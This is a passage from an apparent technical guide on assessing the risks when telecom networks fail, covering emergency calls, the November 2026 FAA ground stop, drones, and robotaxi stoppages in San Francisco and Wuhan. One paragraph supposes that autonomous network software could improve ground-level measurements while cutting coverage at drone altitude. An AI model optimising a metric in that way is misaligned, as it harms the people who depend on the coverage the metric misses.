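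An assessor can forecast N for a future outage by multiplying the emergency calls per hour, the hours until service returns, and the share of calls that no fallback carries. In the 14-hour outage of 2025, the gateway that Nokia locked received about 43 attempts an hour, of which about 32 failed. Optus had another outage on 11 September 2026, after a hardware failure at an exchange. It lasted 76 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia* (2026), and blocked 46 emergency calls, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026). That is about 36 an hour, slightly more than in 2025, but the total was a tenth as large because the outage was much shorter. At one death per 575 failed calls, the expected toll would be 0.08 deaths, compared with 0.8 for the 2025 outage.

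## Assessing the risk to aircraft when ground networks fail

Most of the danger to aircraft comes in the first minutes of an outage, before controllers have stopped departures and found a safe place for the flights already in the air. After that, a long outage mainly causes delay, whereas the harm from failed emergency calls keeps growing until service returns.

### What air traffic control sends over the ground

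Tower controllers guide an airliner during take-off and landing, approach controllers guide it in the area around the airport, and controllers in en route centres guide it over the long stretch in between. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the 22 en route centres in the United States, according to *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026).

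An en route controller may be hundreds of miles from an aircraft, too far for a direct radio signal. The controller's voice therefore travels over a telecoms line to a transmitter nearer the aircraft, and the pilot's reply comes back the same way. Ground lines also carry three other things that controllers need:

| What the ground network carries | What controllers lose without it | What may still work |
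|---|---|---|
| Radar data from remote sites | Sight of the aircraft | Other radars covering the same area, and position reports by radio |
| Controllers' radio | The ability to redirect aircraft | Another transmitter, a relay through another pilot, or a satellite phone |
| Flight plans | Details of which aircraft are coming and where they are going | Reading the details out by phone |
| Calls between centres | The ability to agree how to hand over an aircraft | Mobile phones |

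Many of the substitutes in the last column also need ground lines. When the Memphis en route centre lost most of its lines in September 2007, controllers used their own mobile phones to coordinate with neighbouring centres. A dependency map should show whether those phones and the centre's lines rely on the same operator. The FAA is introducing text messages between controllers and pilots, but these also have to cross the ground network to reach the controller.

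### What an aircraft can do by itself

An aircraft can stay in the air without the ground network, and its pilots can navigate with onboard instruments, satellite signals and radio beacons. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at MIT, told Bohrer and D'Innocenzio that pilots can still talk directly to other pilots nearby, and that a tower without radio can signal to them with beams of light.

Airliners also carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which exchanges signals directly with equipment on other aircraft. If two aircraft get too close, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before they would pass. TCAS is a last resort that can't arrange arrivals at a busy airport, and many small aircraft don't carry it.

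US rules also cover what pilots should do if they lose radio contact. In clear weather, they should stay out of cloud and land as soon as practicable. In cloud, they follow the last route the controller gave them, at an altitude set by the rules, so the controller can predict their path and move other aircraft out of the way. But this procedure suits a single aircraft with a broken radio. In a ground failure, the controller may be unable to talk to any aircraft, even though their radios all work.

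### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing copper lines with fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, described what happened to a House subcommittee on 1 December. His testimony in NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) and the times and figures from other accounts give this sequence:

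1. On 21 October, a technician tried to install a new device at El Dorado and failed.
2. On 13 November, a Friday, L3Harris tried again. The main fibre line had a fault that the technician didn't know about, which prevented him from configuring the device properly.
3. He "forced it through", in Bedford's words, and this set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line.
4. At about 3:30pm Eastern time, radar and radio became unstable at 17 of the 22 en route centres. The trouble also spread to some approach control facilities.
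5. At about 3:54pm, the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, which held departing aircraft on the ground. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air.
6. L3Harris cut off El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had done similar work three weeks earlier. The network became stable again, and departures resumed at 8:15pm.

The ground stop lasted about four hours and 20 minutes, the longest since 11 September 2001. The order exempted medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement, according to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026).

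*Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026) cites an FAA figure of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. This surge was small by modern standards, but it destabilised equipment that used 1980s technology. Controllers always had some working frequencies and radars, but the failures moved from centre to centre. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, called this a "rolling outage" and said it was especially problematic because nobody could predict which centre would have trouble next. A controller can't safely hand aircraft to a neighbouring centre that may lose its radios ten minutes later.

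AI does not seem to have been involved. A person made the change, and ordinary network equipment spread the messages. The FAA had recently introduced SMART, an AI tool that gives controllers recommendations, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it was not connected to the systems that display radar data and flight plans.

### Who was to blame, and has the FAA confirmed it?

L3Harris explained on 30 November that it had found "an incompatibility between two different types of network routers", which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The company said it had asked the router manufacturer, which it did not name, for a software change.

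The new device was a Juniper product, made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). HPE replied that the device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail", and that nobody had asked HPE for new router software (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). It also said the device was a bridge between old circuits and modern ones, not a router. This would suggest that L3Harris had asked Cisco, which made the older routers, for the software, but Cisco has refused to comment. HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, added that someone had turned on multicasting, which sends one message to many recipients, and that the device did not need this feature (Ryan, 2026, *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*).

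Duffy's account to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December differed slightly from Bedford's. Bedford had stressed the faulty fibre line, but Duffy said L3Harris had misconfigured the router and created a "loop of data", according to ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026).

These explanations could all be true. A device with an unnecessary multicasting feature might have sent messages down the copper backup because the fibre was faulty, and the older routers might then have kept passing them on. Bedford said the flood needed "three different elements" to combine at the same moment, and he called this a design flaw. This account also fits the FAA's first remedy, which was to turn off one function on more than 60 other Juniper devices. Duffy described this as stopping "their ability to broadcast". CenturyLink's 2018 flood also travelled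 over a feature that nobody was using.

The FAA has confirmed part of the cause, with its administrator telling Congress that a bad installation on a faulty line triggered the flood. But at the end of November, the agency's public account, dated 15 November, still described the root cause as under investigation. A spokesperson declined to comment on L3Harris's findings, and the FAA does not appear to have published a technical report explaining why the messages multiplied. The Transportation Department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

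Each party also has a reason to prefer its own version. L3Harris and HPE have contracts and reputations to protect. Duffy blamed old equipment on the first evening, and within days the administration raised its request for money to modernise air traffic control from $30 billion to $50 billion. Old equipment made the network easier to overload, but installing new equipment triggered the failure. In O'Brien (2026), *Did the FAA Just Crash Its Own Network?*, the veteran FAA engineer Rick Castaldo offers another explanation, that the agency has steadily lost the engineering expertise it needs. If he is right, money for new equipment would not be enough, because somebody still has to check how the old and new parts behave together.

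Officials said L3Harris had installed 68 similar devices without trouble, but with a sample that small, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4% at the 95% confidence level. The record may also include a failure, since Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) mentions another router that malfunctioned in Texas a few weeks earlier.

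The choice of denominator matters even more. An assessor can count the one national outage against the 69 installations of this device or against the roughly 3,700 copper-to-fibre conversions the FAA has completed. The 1,500 remaining conversions would cause about 22 more national outages at the first rate, if every one used such a device in the same way, and about 0.4 at the second. Neither figure is a forecast, because the FAA has since turned off the suspect function, but the assessor still has to decide which earlier jobs were similar to the next one.

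### Three counts of cancelled flights

Reports of the number of cancelled flights range from nearly 10,000 to about 18,000:

| Count | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 10,000 | Burke | The ground stop and its aftermath, with no dates given |
| 12,462 | FAA, quoted by Hanson | Cancellations in the FAA's account of 15 November, not all directly caused by the stop |
| About 18,000 | FlightAware, quoted by Inquisitr | 13 to 16 November |

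Most of the difference probably comes from the FAA's page being dated a day before FlightAware's period ends, when flights were still disrupted because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Airlines would also have cancelled some of the 18,000 flights for other reasons. If they normally cancel 1% or 2% of about 100,000 flights over four days, that accounts for 1,000 to 2,000 cancellations, so the stop may have led to around 16,000 or 17,000.

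The 827 diversions that had taken place by 7:05pm are more relevant than these figures, none of which measures danger, because a cancelled flight is on the ground. The number of diversions was equal to nearly a quarter of the number of aircraft in the air when the stop began, though some diverted flights may have taken off later from other countries. Each diversion added work for controllers and meant that a crew had to prepare for a new destination.

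### Newark in 2025 and Greece in 2026

A much shorter failure can be more dangerous than a long one if it leaves controllers with neither radar nor radio. In July 2024, the FAA moved the controllers who guide aircraft into Newark, near New York, to a building in Philadelphia, but their radar data still came through New York over telecoms lines. On 28 April 2025, the controllers lost radar for up to 90 seconds, and for part of that time they could not talk to pilots. US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the main line had failed and the backup had not taken over immediately.

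An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers about six nautical miles in 90 seconds. Controllers near an airport commonly keep aircraft three miles apart, so two aircraft on converging paths could close that distance before anyone could warn them. No aircraft collided, but several controllers took leave for trauma, which worsened a staff shortage, and the FAA limited flights at Newark for months.

The radar failed again for about 90 seconds early on 9 May. Afterwards, a controller told the crew of an arriving private jet to stay at or above 3,000 feet in case contact was lost. This precaution is useful on an unreliable network because it keeps the aircraft clear of the ground and lower traffic even if the next instruction never arrives.

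The FAA added fibre lines between New York and Philadelphia, but Newark temporarily lost radar again in September 2026. Bohrer and D'Innocenzio report that railway construction workers accidentally cut a backup fibre line and that the FAA cancelled hundreds of flights. If that cut alone interrupted the radar, the main line was presumably out of use or shared something with the backup.

Greek controllers lost most of their radio frequencies on the morning of 4 January 2026. They could still see aircraft on radar but could barely talk to the pilots. Greece halted departures for several hours, and some incoming flights diverted to other countries. A government-appointed committee blamed a loss of synchronisation between ageing telecoms systems, which filled the frequencies with noise. It found no evidence of a cyberattack. The cause resembles Telstra's wrong date only loosely, in that both failures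 began with a timing mismatch between pieces of equipment.

Newark's failures affected one area, so controllers elsewhere could still help, which is normally one of aviation's best fallbacks. After a contractor set fire to telecoms equipment at the Chicago en route centre in September 2014, neighbouring centres handled much of its airspace for over two weeks. This fallback would have been far less useful on 13 November 2026, because most of the neighbours were unstable too.

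### Does aviation fail safe?

A system fails safe if losing a part of it leaves people in a safe state. A stopped train comes close. A ground stop protects everyone who has not taken off, but an aircraft in the air can't stop and wait for the network to return. It has to land before its fuel runs out.

On 13 November, about 24 minutes passed between the first instability and the ground stop. The FAA handles roughly 45,000 flights a day, which averages about 750 departures every 24 minutes. Unless local controllers had already stopped them, hundreds of aircraft probably took off into airspace where radar and radio were unreliable. The stop was more necessary than the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* suggests in describing it as "an abundance of caution", because each further departure would have given controllers another aircraft to land with failing equipment.

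There appear to be no public reports of a loss of separation that afternoon, meaning two aircraft closer together than the rules allow, but earlier failures show that it can happen. On 14 September 2004, the en route centre near Los Angeles lost voice contact with about 400 aircraft. A technician had not restarted a timer in the radio system on schedule, so it reached zero after almost 50 days, and the backup failed within about a minute. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported at least five losses of separation. Controllers could see on radar that the aircraft were approaching each other but had no way to redirect them.

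On the night of 1 July 2002, a telephone outage blocked a warning that might have prevented a passenger jet and a cargo jet from colliding near Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision killed 71 people. The Swiss controller responsible for both aircraft was covering two workstations alone while technicians worked on the centre's systems. The technicians had switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup line had a fault that nobody had noticed. Controllers in the German city of Karlsruhe saw the danger and called repeatedly, but could not get through.

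TCAS was working on both aircraft. It told the passenger jet's crew to climb, but the controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told them to descend. They followed the controller while the cargo jet was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. Under international rules, pilots must now follow TCAS if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The accident had several causes, and working telephones might not have been enough to prevent it. Still, it is strong evidence against treating aviation's fallbacks as independent. Maintenance that night had weakened several of them, and the controller used a working radio to give an instruction that contradicted TCAS, the last fallback.

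A rough estimate of the danger multiplies four quantities:

expected deaths = A × l × c × n

A is the number of aircraft in the air, l is the number of losses of separation per aircraft, c is the chance that a loss of separation becomes a collision, and n is the number of people on the two aircraft.

In the Los Angeles failure, l was about one in 80. At that rate, 3,500 aircraft would have about 44 losses of separation. If c were one in 10,000, so that one in 10,000 of those losses led to a collision, and the two aircraft together carried 300 people, the chance of a collision would be about one in 230 and the expected number of deaths 1.3. The value of c is invented, and l comes from a single failure in which one centre lost all its radios. Controllers on 13 November had only intermittent trouble, so l was probably much lower that day. At a tenth of the Los Angeles rate, the chance of a collision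 would be one in 2,300 and the expected number of deaths 0.13.

The average is less informative here than it was for emergency calls. A long emergency-call outage may well cause one or two deaths, whereas an air traffic outage will almost certainly cause none but could, very rarely, kill several hundred people. A good record is therefore weak evidence of safety, since even ten national failures without a collision would be compatible with a true risk of up to 26% per failure, which no regulator would accept.

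Lowering A in the formula also reduces the danger. One way is to do risky network work at night, when few aircraft are flying, and the FAA has said it will reconsider the timing of routine maintenance at remote sites. Another is to stop departures sooner. Duffy complained that L3Harris had taken too long to find and contain the fault, and the company has promised better monitoring in response. But controllers should not wait for a diagnosis before holding departures. A centre could agree beforehand to hold them after a set trigger, such as two unexplained radio failures within five minutes, and then investigate. False alarms would delay flights, so the threshold would need testing against past records.

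Delaying flights also creates a small risk, because some stranded passengers drive instead. If 18,000 cancelled flights had carried 100 people each, and one passenger in 20 had instead driven 500 miles, with an average of 1.5 people per car, they would have added 30 million miles of driving. At typical US rates, that would lead to about 0.4 deaths. The inputs are guesses, but the result is large enough to matter when compared with the collision estimate. It supports restoring flights promptly once the network is stable, but it does not justify letting aircraft take off while controllers' radios are failing.

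### Drones controlled over mobile networks

A drone controlled over a mobile network depends on the ground network more directly than an airliner does, because nobody on board can take over. The link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the drone's position, often with video, back to the pilot.

When the link drops, the drone follows a plan the operator loaded beforehand. Depending on the model and the place, it may wait for the link to return, continue along its route, fly back to its starting point or land. None of these is always best. Landing immediately is sensible over an empty field but dangerous over a motorway, and a drone that climbs before flying home could enter the path of a helicopter.

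European product rules for several classes of small drone require a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or end the flight with less danger to others. Under the usual European method for assessing riskier flights, the operator must also show that no probable failure of the drone, or of any outside system that supports it, such as a mobile network, would take the drone out of its planned area. In the United States, the Part 107 rules for small drones normally require the pilot to keep the drone in sight. To fly beyond sight under Part 107, an operator needs an FAA waiver and must explain how it will keep the flight safe, including when the link fails. The FAA proposed separate rules for such flights in August 2025.

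A plan that works for one drone can fail when a network outage disconnects all of them. Suppose a delivery depot has 30 drones in the air, up to 10 km away, and they all fly back at 20 metres a second. They would arrive within about eight minutes. If the depot can land one a minute and each drone has enough charge to wait ten minutes, about 18 could land there and the other 12 would have to land elsewhere. The operator therefore needs several landing sites and must program each drone with its own before take-off, because the depot can't send instructions during the outage.

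A second SIM card from another network would help keep a drone connected if the two networks don't share masts, backhaul or power. Camp-on would not help, because it carries emergency calls but not a drone's data. Drone operators should also test how their aircraft respond to a link that keeps dropping and returning, a fault that defeated V/Line's satellite phones. A badly designed drone might repeatedly turn for home and resume its delivery until its battery ran low.

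Making mobile networks more autonomous could add another risk. Operators angle their antennas mainly to serve phones on the ground, and drones often rely on weaker signals that leak upwards. Software that changes an antenna's angle or temporarily shuts down a lightly used carrier could improve every measurement taken at ground level while removing coverage at 100 metres. This problem is expected but has not been recorded. An operator that sells drone connections could guard against it by measuring coverage at flying height and using the results in the closed loop's evaluation step.

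## Assessing the risk to connected and driverless vehicles

Most cars can steer and brake without a connection. The danger comes from functions that need one, especially in driverless cars that stop in the road when they lose contact with the people or servers they rely on.

### What a lost connection takes away

| Function | Needs a mobile network? | What happens if the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
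| Steering, braking and automatic emergency braking | No | Nothing changes, because the computers are in the car |
| Direct radio between vehicles | Not in its usual form | Warnings still reach vehicles a few hundred metres away |
| Automatic crash calls | Yes, though another operator's may do | The emergency services learn of the crash only when somebody phones |
| Remote advice to a driverless car | Yes, from time to time | The car drives on until it needs help |
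| Remote driving | Yes, all the time | The car has lost its driver and must stop |

Cars use direct radio to send their position and speed to nearby vehicles several times a second. In one version, base stations decide which car transmits when, so a dependency map should record which version a fleet uses. Cars also sign these messages with certificates that they renew over a network, so a very long outage could leave them without valid ones.

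Automatic crash calls matter most when the people in the car can't phone for help. Since 2018, the European Union has required new car models to carry eCall, a system that dials 112 and sends the car's location after a serious crash. Because this is an emergency call, it can use another operator's network. Many older units work only over 2G or 3G, which operators are closing, so they can fail even when the 4G network is working. China has also drafted a mandatory standard for crash calls, according to Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026).

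The added risk from lost crash calls is small in most outages. A region with 1,000 serious crashes a year can expect about 1.6 in a 14-hour outage. If one in ten of those crashes leaves nobody at the scene able to phone for help, such a crash would happen about once in every six outages of that length.

### How a driverless car gets help from a person

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance. In remote assistance, the car drives itself and a person only gives advice. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses remote assistance, which typically works like this:

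1. The car meets something its software is unsure about, such as a traffic light with no power.
2. It slows or stops, and sends a question with pictures from its cameras.
3. The question waits in a queue until a helper is free.
4. The helper answers, for example that the junction is clear.
5. The car's software checks that it can follow the advice safely, then drives on.

If no answer comes, the car should bring itself to a minimal risk condition, the safest state it can reach by itself:

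1. The software establishes that it can't continue, because a sensor has failed, say, or a question has gone unanswered for too long.
2. It checks what still works. A car with failed cameras can't go looking for a parking space.
3. It picks the best stopping place within reach: a car park or side street if possible, then the hard shoulder or the kerb, and the traffic lane only as a last resort.
4. It turns on the hazard lights, drives there and stops.
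5. It reports its position if it can, and waits for the connection to return or for someone to collect it.

SAE, the engineering body that defines the usual levels of driving automation, sets no minimum for how good a car's stopping place must be, so companies can interpret what is acceptable very differently. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith says in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has argued for such a minimum for four years. At SAE's level 3, a person must be ready to take over. At level 4, the car must cope alone within the conditions it was built for. (These levels are unrelated to the TM Forum's levels for networks.) Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably only level 3. If he is right, some cars on the road as level 4 depend on people more than the label implies.

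### A remotely driven car at 50 km/h

A remotely driven car has much less time. At 50 km/h it covers 13.9 metres a second. If its software waits 2 seconds before treating the link as lost, the car travels 28 metres with nobody in control. Gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, then takes

13.9² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 32 metres.

The car stops about 6.6 seconds after the link fails, having travelled about 60 metres. At 100 km/h it would need about 184 metres. These distances assume a straight, clear road. On a bend, 28 metres without steering is enough to leave the lane, so even a remotely driven car needs software that can hold its lane and brake for obstacles.

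Cutting the wait before braking from 2 seconds to half a second would shorten the stopping distance by 21 metres at 50 km/h. But if the link often drops for a second, the car would brake at every gap, and each needless stop would risk a rear-end collision. Driving slower avoids this trade-off, because at 30 km/h the car stops in about 28 metres even with the 2-second wait. A remote driving company should therefore measure how long the gaps last on each route, and set the speed limit and the wait together.

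### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to a California regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11pm.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a helper to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer. This worked for about five hours. At around 5pm, requests rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars were left waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55pm. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

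Some invented numbers show how quickly such a queue can take over. Suppose ten helpers serve 800 cars and each question takes half a minute, so the helpers can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day each car asks once an hour. That makes about 13 questions a minute, and nobody waits long. In a blackout, each car asks again after every 10 minutes of driving. Questions pile up until the number of waiting cars balances the flow, which happens when

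800 ÷ (10 + W) = 20,

where W is the average wait in minutes. W comes to 30 minutes, and 600 of the 800 cars are standing still. Doubling the number of helpers would still leave 400 cars waiting, and clearing the queue by hiring alone would take about 40 helpers. If the cars asked only once every 45 minutes, the original ten could cope.

Waymo has chosen to have its cars ask staff to confirm crossings less often. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross junctions where the signals are out with fewer requests. An internal alert warns staff when requests jump. With fewer requests, nobody double-checks some of the crossings, so the cars have to judge more of them correctly on their own. Waymo has published no figures that show whether they do.

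Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among 829 robotaxis (driverless taxis). The city's transport authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, so it seems to have counted stops as cars. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, about 63, staff or emergency workers had to move the car.

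SFCTA reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. It does not report whether the delays harmed anyone. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two cars that emergency workers moved by hand, which is a narrower measure.

The city's dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo, making 31 calls to its line for emergency services and once spending 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA says Waymo blamed these delays, too, on the surge in requests from cars. This was a common-cause failure because the event that stranded the cars also overloaded the people who could have moved them.

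The mobile network's role is less clear. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, but Waymo's accounts don't mention a network outage. Many cars must have had a working connection, since so many requests reached the helpers, but some others may have lost theirs. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, called the event a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The queue supports his view, although making cars wait at junctions was also a software design decision.

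### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police say driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began to halt on main roads and elevated expressways in the Chinese city of Wuhan at 8:57pm, some of them in fast lanes (TechNode, 2026). There was no blackout or storm. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer's count of at least 100 cars.

Passengers could open the doors of the stopped robotaxis, but some feared the traffic. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, one man said that he spent nearly two hours on a ring road with trucks passing on both sides, and that the car's emergency call system was useless. Police reported no injuries, but videos described in Wang (2026), *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, appear to show other drivers hitting some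 of the stopped cars from behind.

The police gave the cause only as a "system failure". The Chinese commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026) says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their minimal risk strategy of stopping where they were. Outside experts quoted in Internet Info Agency (2026) also thought a broken communication link was the likely cause. Neither account is an official finding. A car receives no reply whether the server has crashed or the link has broken, so it cannot distinguish the two. But stranded passengers managed to phone customer service and the police, so the public mobile network was probably working, and the fault more likely lay in Baidu's servers or their connection to the network.

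Baidu suspended Apollo Go in Wuhan the next day. China then stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). The service was back in three Wuhan districts by early August, as 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports.

Groups of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco twice more in 2026. On 4 July, dozens were stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. In November, several could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

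| Stoppage | What failed | Mobile network | Emergency vehicles blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Mains power, then the supply of human helpers | Reported down in places, effect on the cars unknown | Yes |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | Probably Baidu's servers or their link to the cars | Probably working for ordinary phones | Not established |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | Charge in some cars, after long congestion | No known failure | Not established |
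| San Francisco, November 2026 | The cars' ability to handle flooded streets | No known failure | Not established |

Nobody has publicly traced any of these stoppages to automated control of a telecoms network, but they show what a fleet may do when it loses its support for any reason. If a network controller wrongly cut mobile data across a city, it could stop every fleet that relied on that network at the same time.

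### Is stopping safe?

Engineers often treat stopping as the safe outcome, and it usually is for a single car with a serious fault. A car that can't detect pedestrians should stop, even if it blocks a lane. It also isn't obviously better for a car to keep driving for hours without a connection, since its passengers couldn't reach the company and nobody could redirect it away from a fire.

But the argument holds only if other traffic can get around the stopped car. When ARTC's trains lost their radios in Australia, they could wait on track that the signals still protected, whereas a car stopped on an expressway has no such protection from the fast traffic behind it.

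The number of cars matters as well. Suppose a city has 5,000 stretches of road and an ambulance uses 30 of them, and a stopped car has a 20% chance of blocking the stretch it is on. With n cars stopped at random, the chance that at least one blocks the ambulance is roughly

1 − e^(−n × 0.2 × 30 ÷ 5,000).

| Cars stopped | Chance of blocking a given ambulance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 11% |
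| 600 | 51% |

The inputs are invented, and real fleets would probably do worse because both taxis and ambulances favour main roads. An earthquake or large fire could also disconnect the cars just when the city needs the most ambulances. Smith points out that stopped robotaxis also block one another. Helpers who answer questions in the order they arrive may spend their time on a car that can't move until the one in front has gone.

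Even a single stopped car can do harm in the wrong place. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that in March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. It also quotes a San Francisco fire chief who said that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car, which leaves the job to his crews.

A fleet operator should consider where a car stopped and how many others stopped with it before counting the stop as safe. Each car should instead aim to finish the manoeuvre it has begun, leave the junction or main road, and park out of the way, using only its onboard equipment. A car should stop in a lane only if it physically can't do more.

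### Rules on lost connections

China's new standard, GB 44721-2026, deals with this risk most directly. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers level 3 and level 4 vehicles. Sun Hang, who helped draft it, told Xinhua that a level 4 car must aim to move itself to a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). A draft from June, described by 数智研究社, also required the car to use its own systems to cope with an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance. A fleet that met the draft's requirement should not stop the way Baidu's Apollo Go fleet did, but Apollo Go returned to Wuhan's roads eleven months before the standard takes effect.

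Countries at the United Nations approved a global technical regulation on automated driving in June 2026, according to the Chinese state television report *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (央视新闻, 2026). The report describes China's mandatory standard as consistent with the UN text on the main points but more detailed. A global technical regulation does not bind carmakers until countries put it into their own law. The older UN Regulation 157, for level 3 systems, requires the car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't take over when asked.

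The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires such a manoeuvre too. It allows a remote person to assist the vehicle but not drive it, so losing the connection should never leave the vehicle without a driver. National law governs remote driving, which Germany has allowed under a trial ordinance since December 2025.

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will make a licensed operator responsible for cars with no driver on board. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can apply for passenger service permits, and the authority that grants them must consult emergency services likely to be substantially affected. A fire service could use this consultation to ask where the cars will go if they lose their network connection.

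California requires a company that tests driverless cars to keep a communication link with each one and to monitor it. Since July 2026, a law known as AB 1777 has also let emergency officials order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet accordingly within two minutes. The company's instruction has to reach the cars over a network, so the law offers little protection in an outage that disconnects them. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles was already writing further rules in December 2025, so an operator should check the current version.

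The robotics researcher Missy Cummings argued in the same article that the US government should regulate remote operations and require a backup for them. Waymo told the California regulator that the blackout had raised no safety issue that the regulator's current rulemaking needed to address. Cummings has the better case, because outsiders can't judge the risk without knowing how many remote staff a fleet has. SFCTA reported that Waymo declined to give the city its ratio of remote staff to cars.

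### Tests for a fleet operator

A company can run most of these tests on a closed track or in simulation, and should repeat them when its fleet grows.

1. Disconnect one car in the middle of a junction, on an expressway and in a tunnel. Record where it stops and whether a fire engine could get past.
2. Make the link drop and return every few seconds, then leave it up while the servers give no answers. Check that the car doesn't keep starting and stopping.
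3. Simulate a disconnection of the whole fleet at the busiest hour. Plot the stopped cars on a map of ambulance routes and count the blocked ones.
4. Raise the number of questions per car until the queue for helpers starts to grow. Set the trigger for suspending service well below that point. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service once requests had surged.
5. Have the fire service ring the emergency line during test 4. If the same staff answer cars and callers, move some of them to a separate team.
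6. Unplug each SIM card in turn. As with drones, the two networks should not share equipment.
7. Cut the power to a depot and see how many cars can still charge or park. Waymo began recalling cars at about 3pm on the day of the blackout because its own buildings had lost power, two hours before its helpers fell behind.
8. Put a volunteer in the back seat, disconnect the car and ask them to get help. In Wuhan, this test would have exposed a problem if the emergency button depended on the same servers as the car.
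9. Reconnect every car at once, and check that helpers can clear the cars that are blocking others before they deal with the rest.

Training also helps, and SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives guidance on training and assessing remote assistants. But in the invented San Francisco example, even if the assistants worked a quarter faster, about 550 of the 800 cars would still be waiting at any moment.

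## Deciding how much control to give to software

Software that only recommends changes can do little harm by itself, but it may be too slow to prevent harm. Software that chooses how to meet a goal can react within seconds, but it can meet the goal in a way nobody wanted.

### One intent, from request to repair

An intent specifies the result wanted from a network and leaves the method to software. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a system should work. It was published as RFC 9315, in the same series as the internet's standards, but it comes from a research group and is not a standard. It classes "when a link is too busy, send an alert" as a rule rather than an intent, because it specifies the action to take. One of its examples of an intent is that traffic-signal data should use redundant connections "that avoid fate sharing", meaning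 that they should not fail from a common cause.

Suppose an engineer writes: "Keep the ambulance control room connected to its radio site if any one cable or router fails." With invented details, the intent would go through these steps:

1. Translation: the software looks for a main path and a backup path that have no cable or router in common, and works out the settings for each router.
2. Checking: it asks the engineer about anything the request leaves open. For example, do two cables in the same duct count as one? The engineer says they do, so the software picks a different backup path. Clemm and colleagues expect this to take several rounds.
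3. Installation: the software configures the routers on both paths and confirms that each one accepted its settings.
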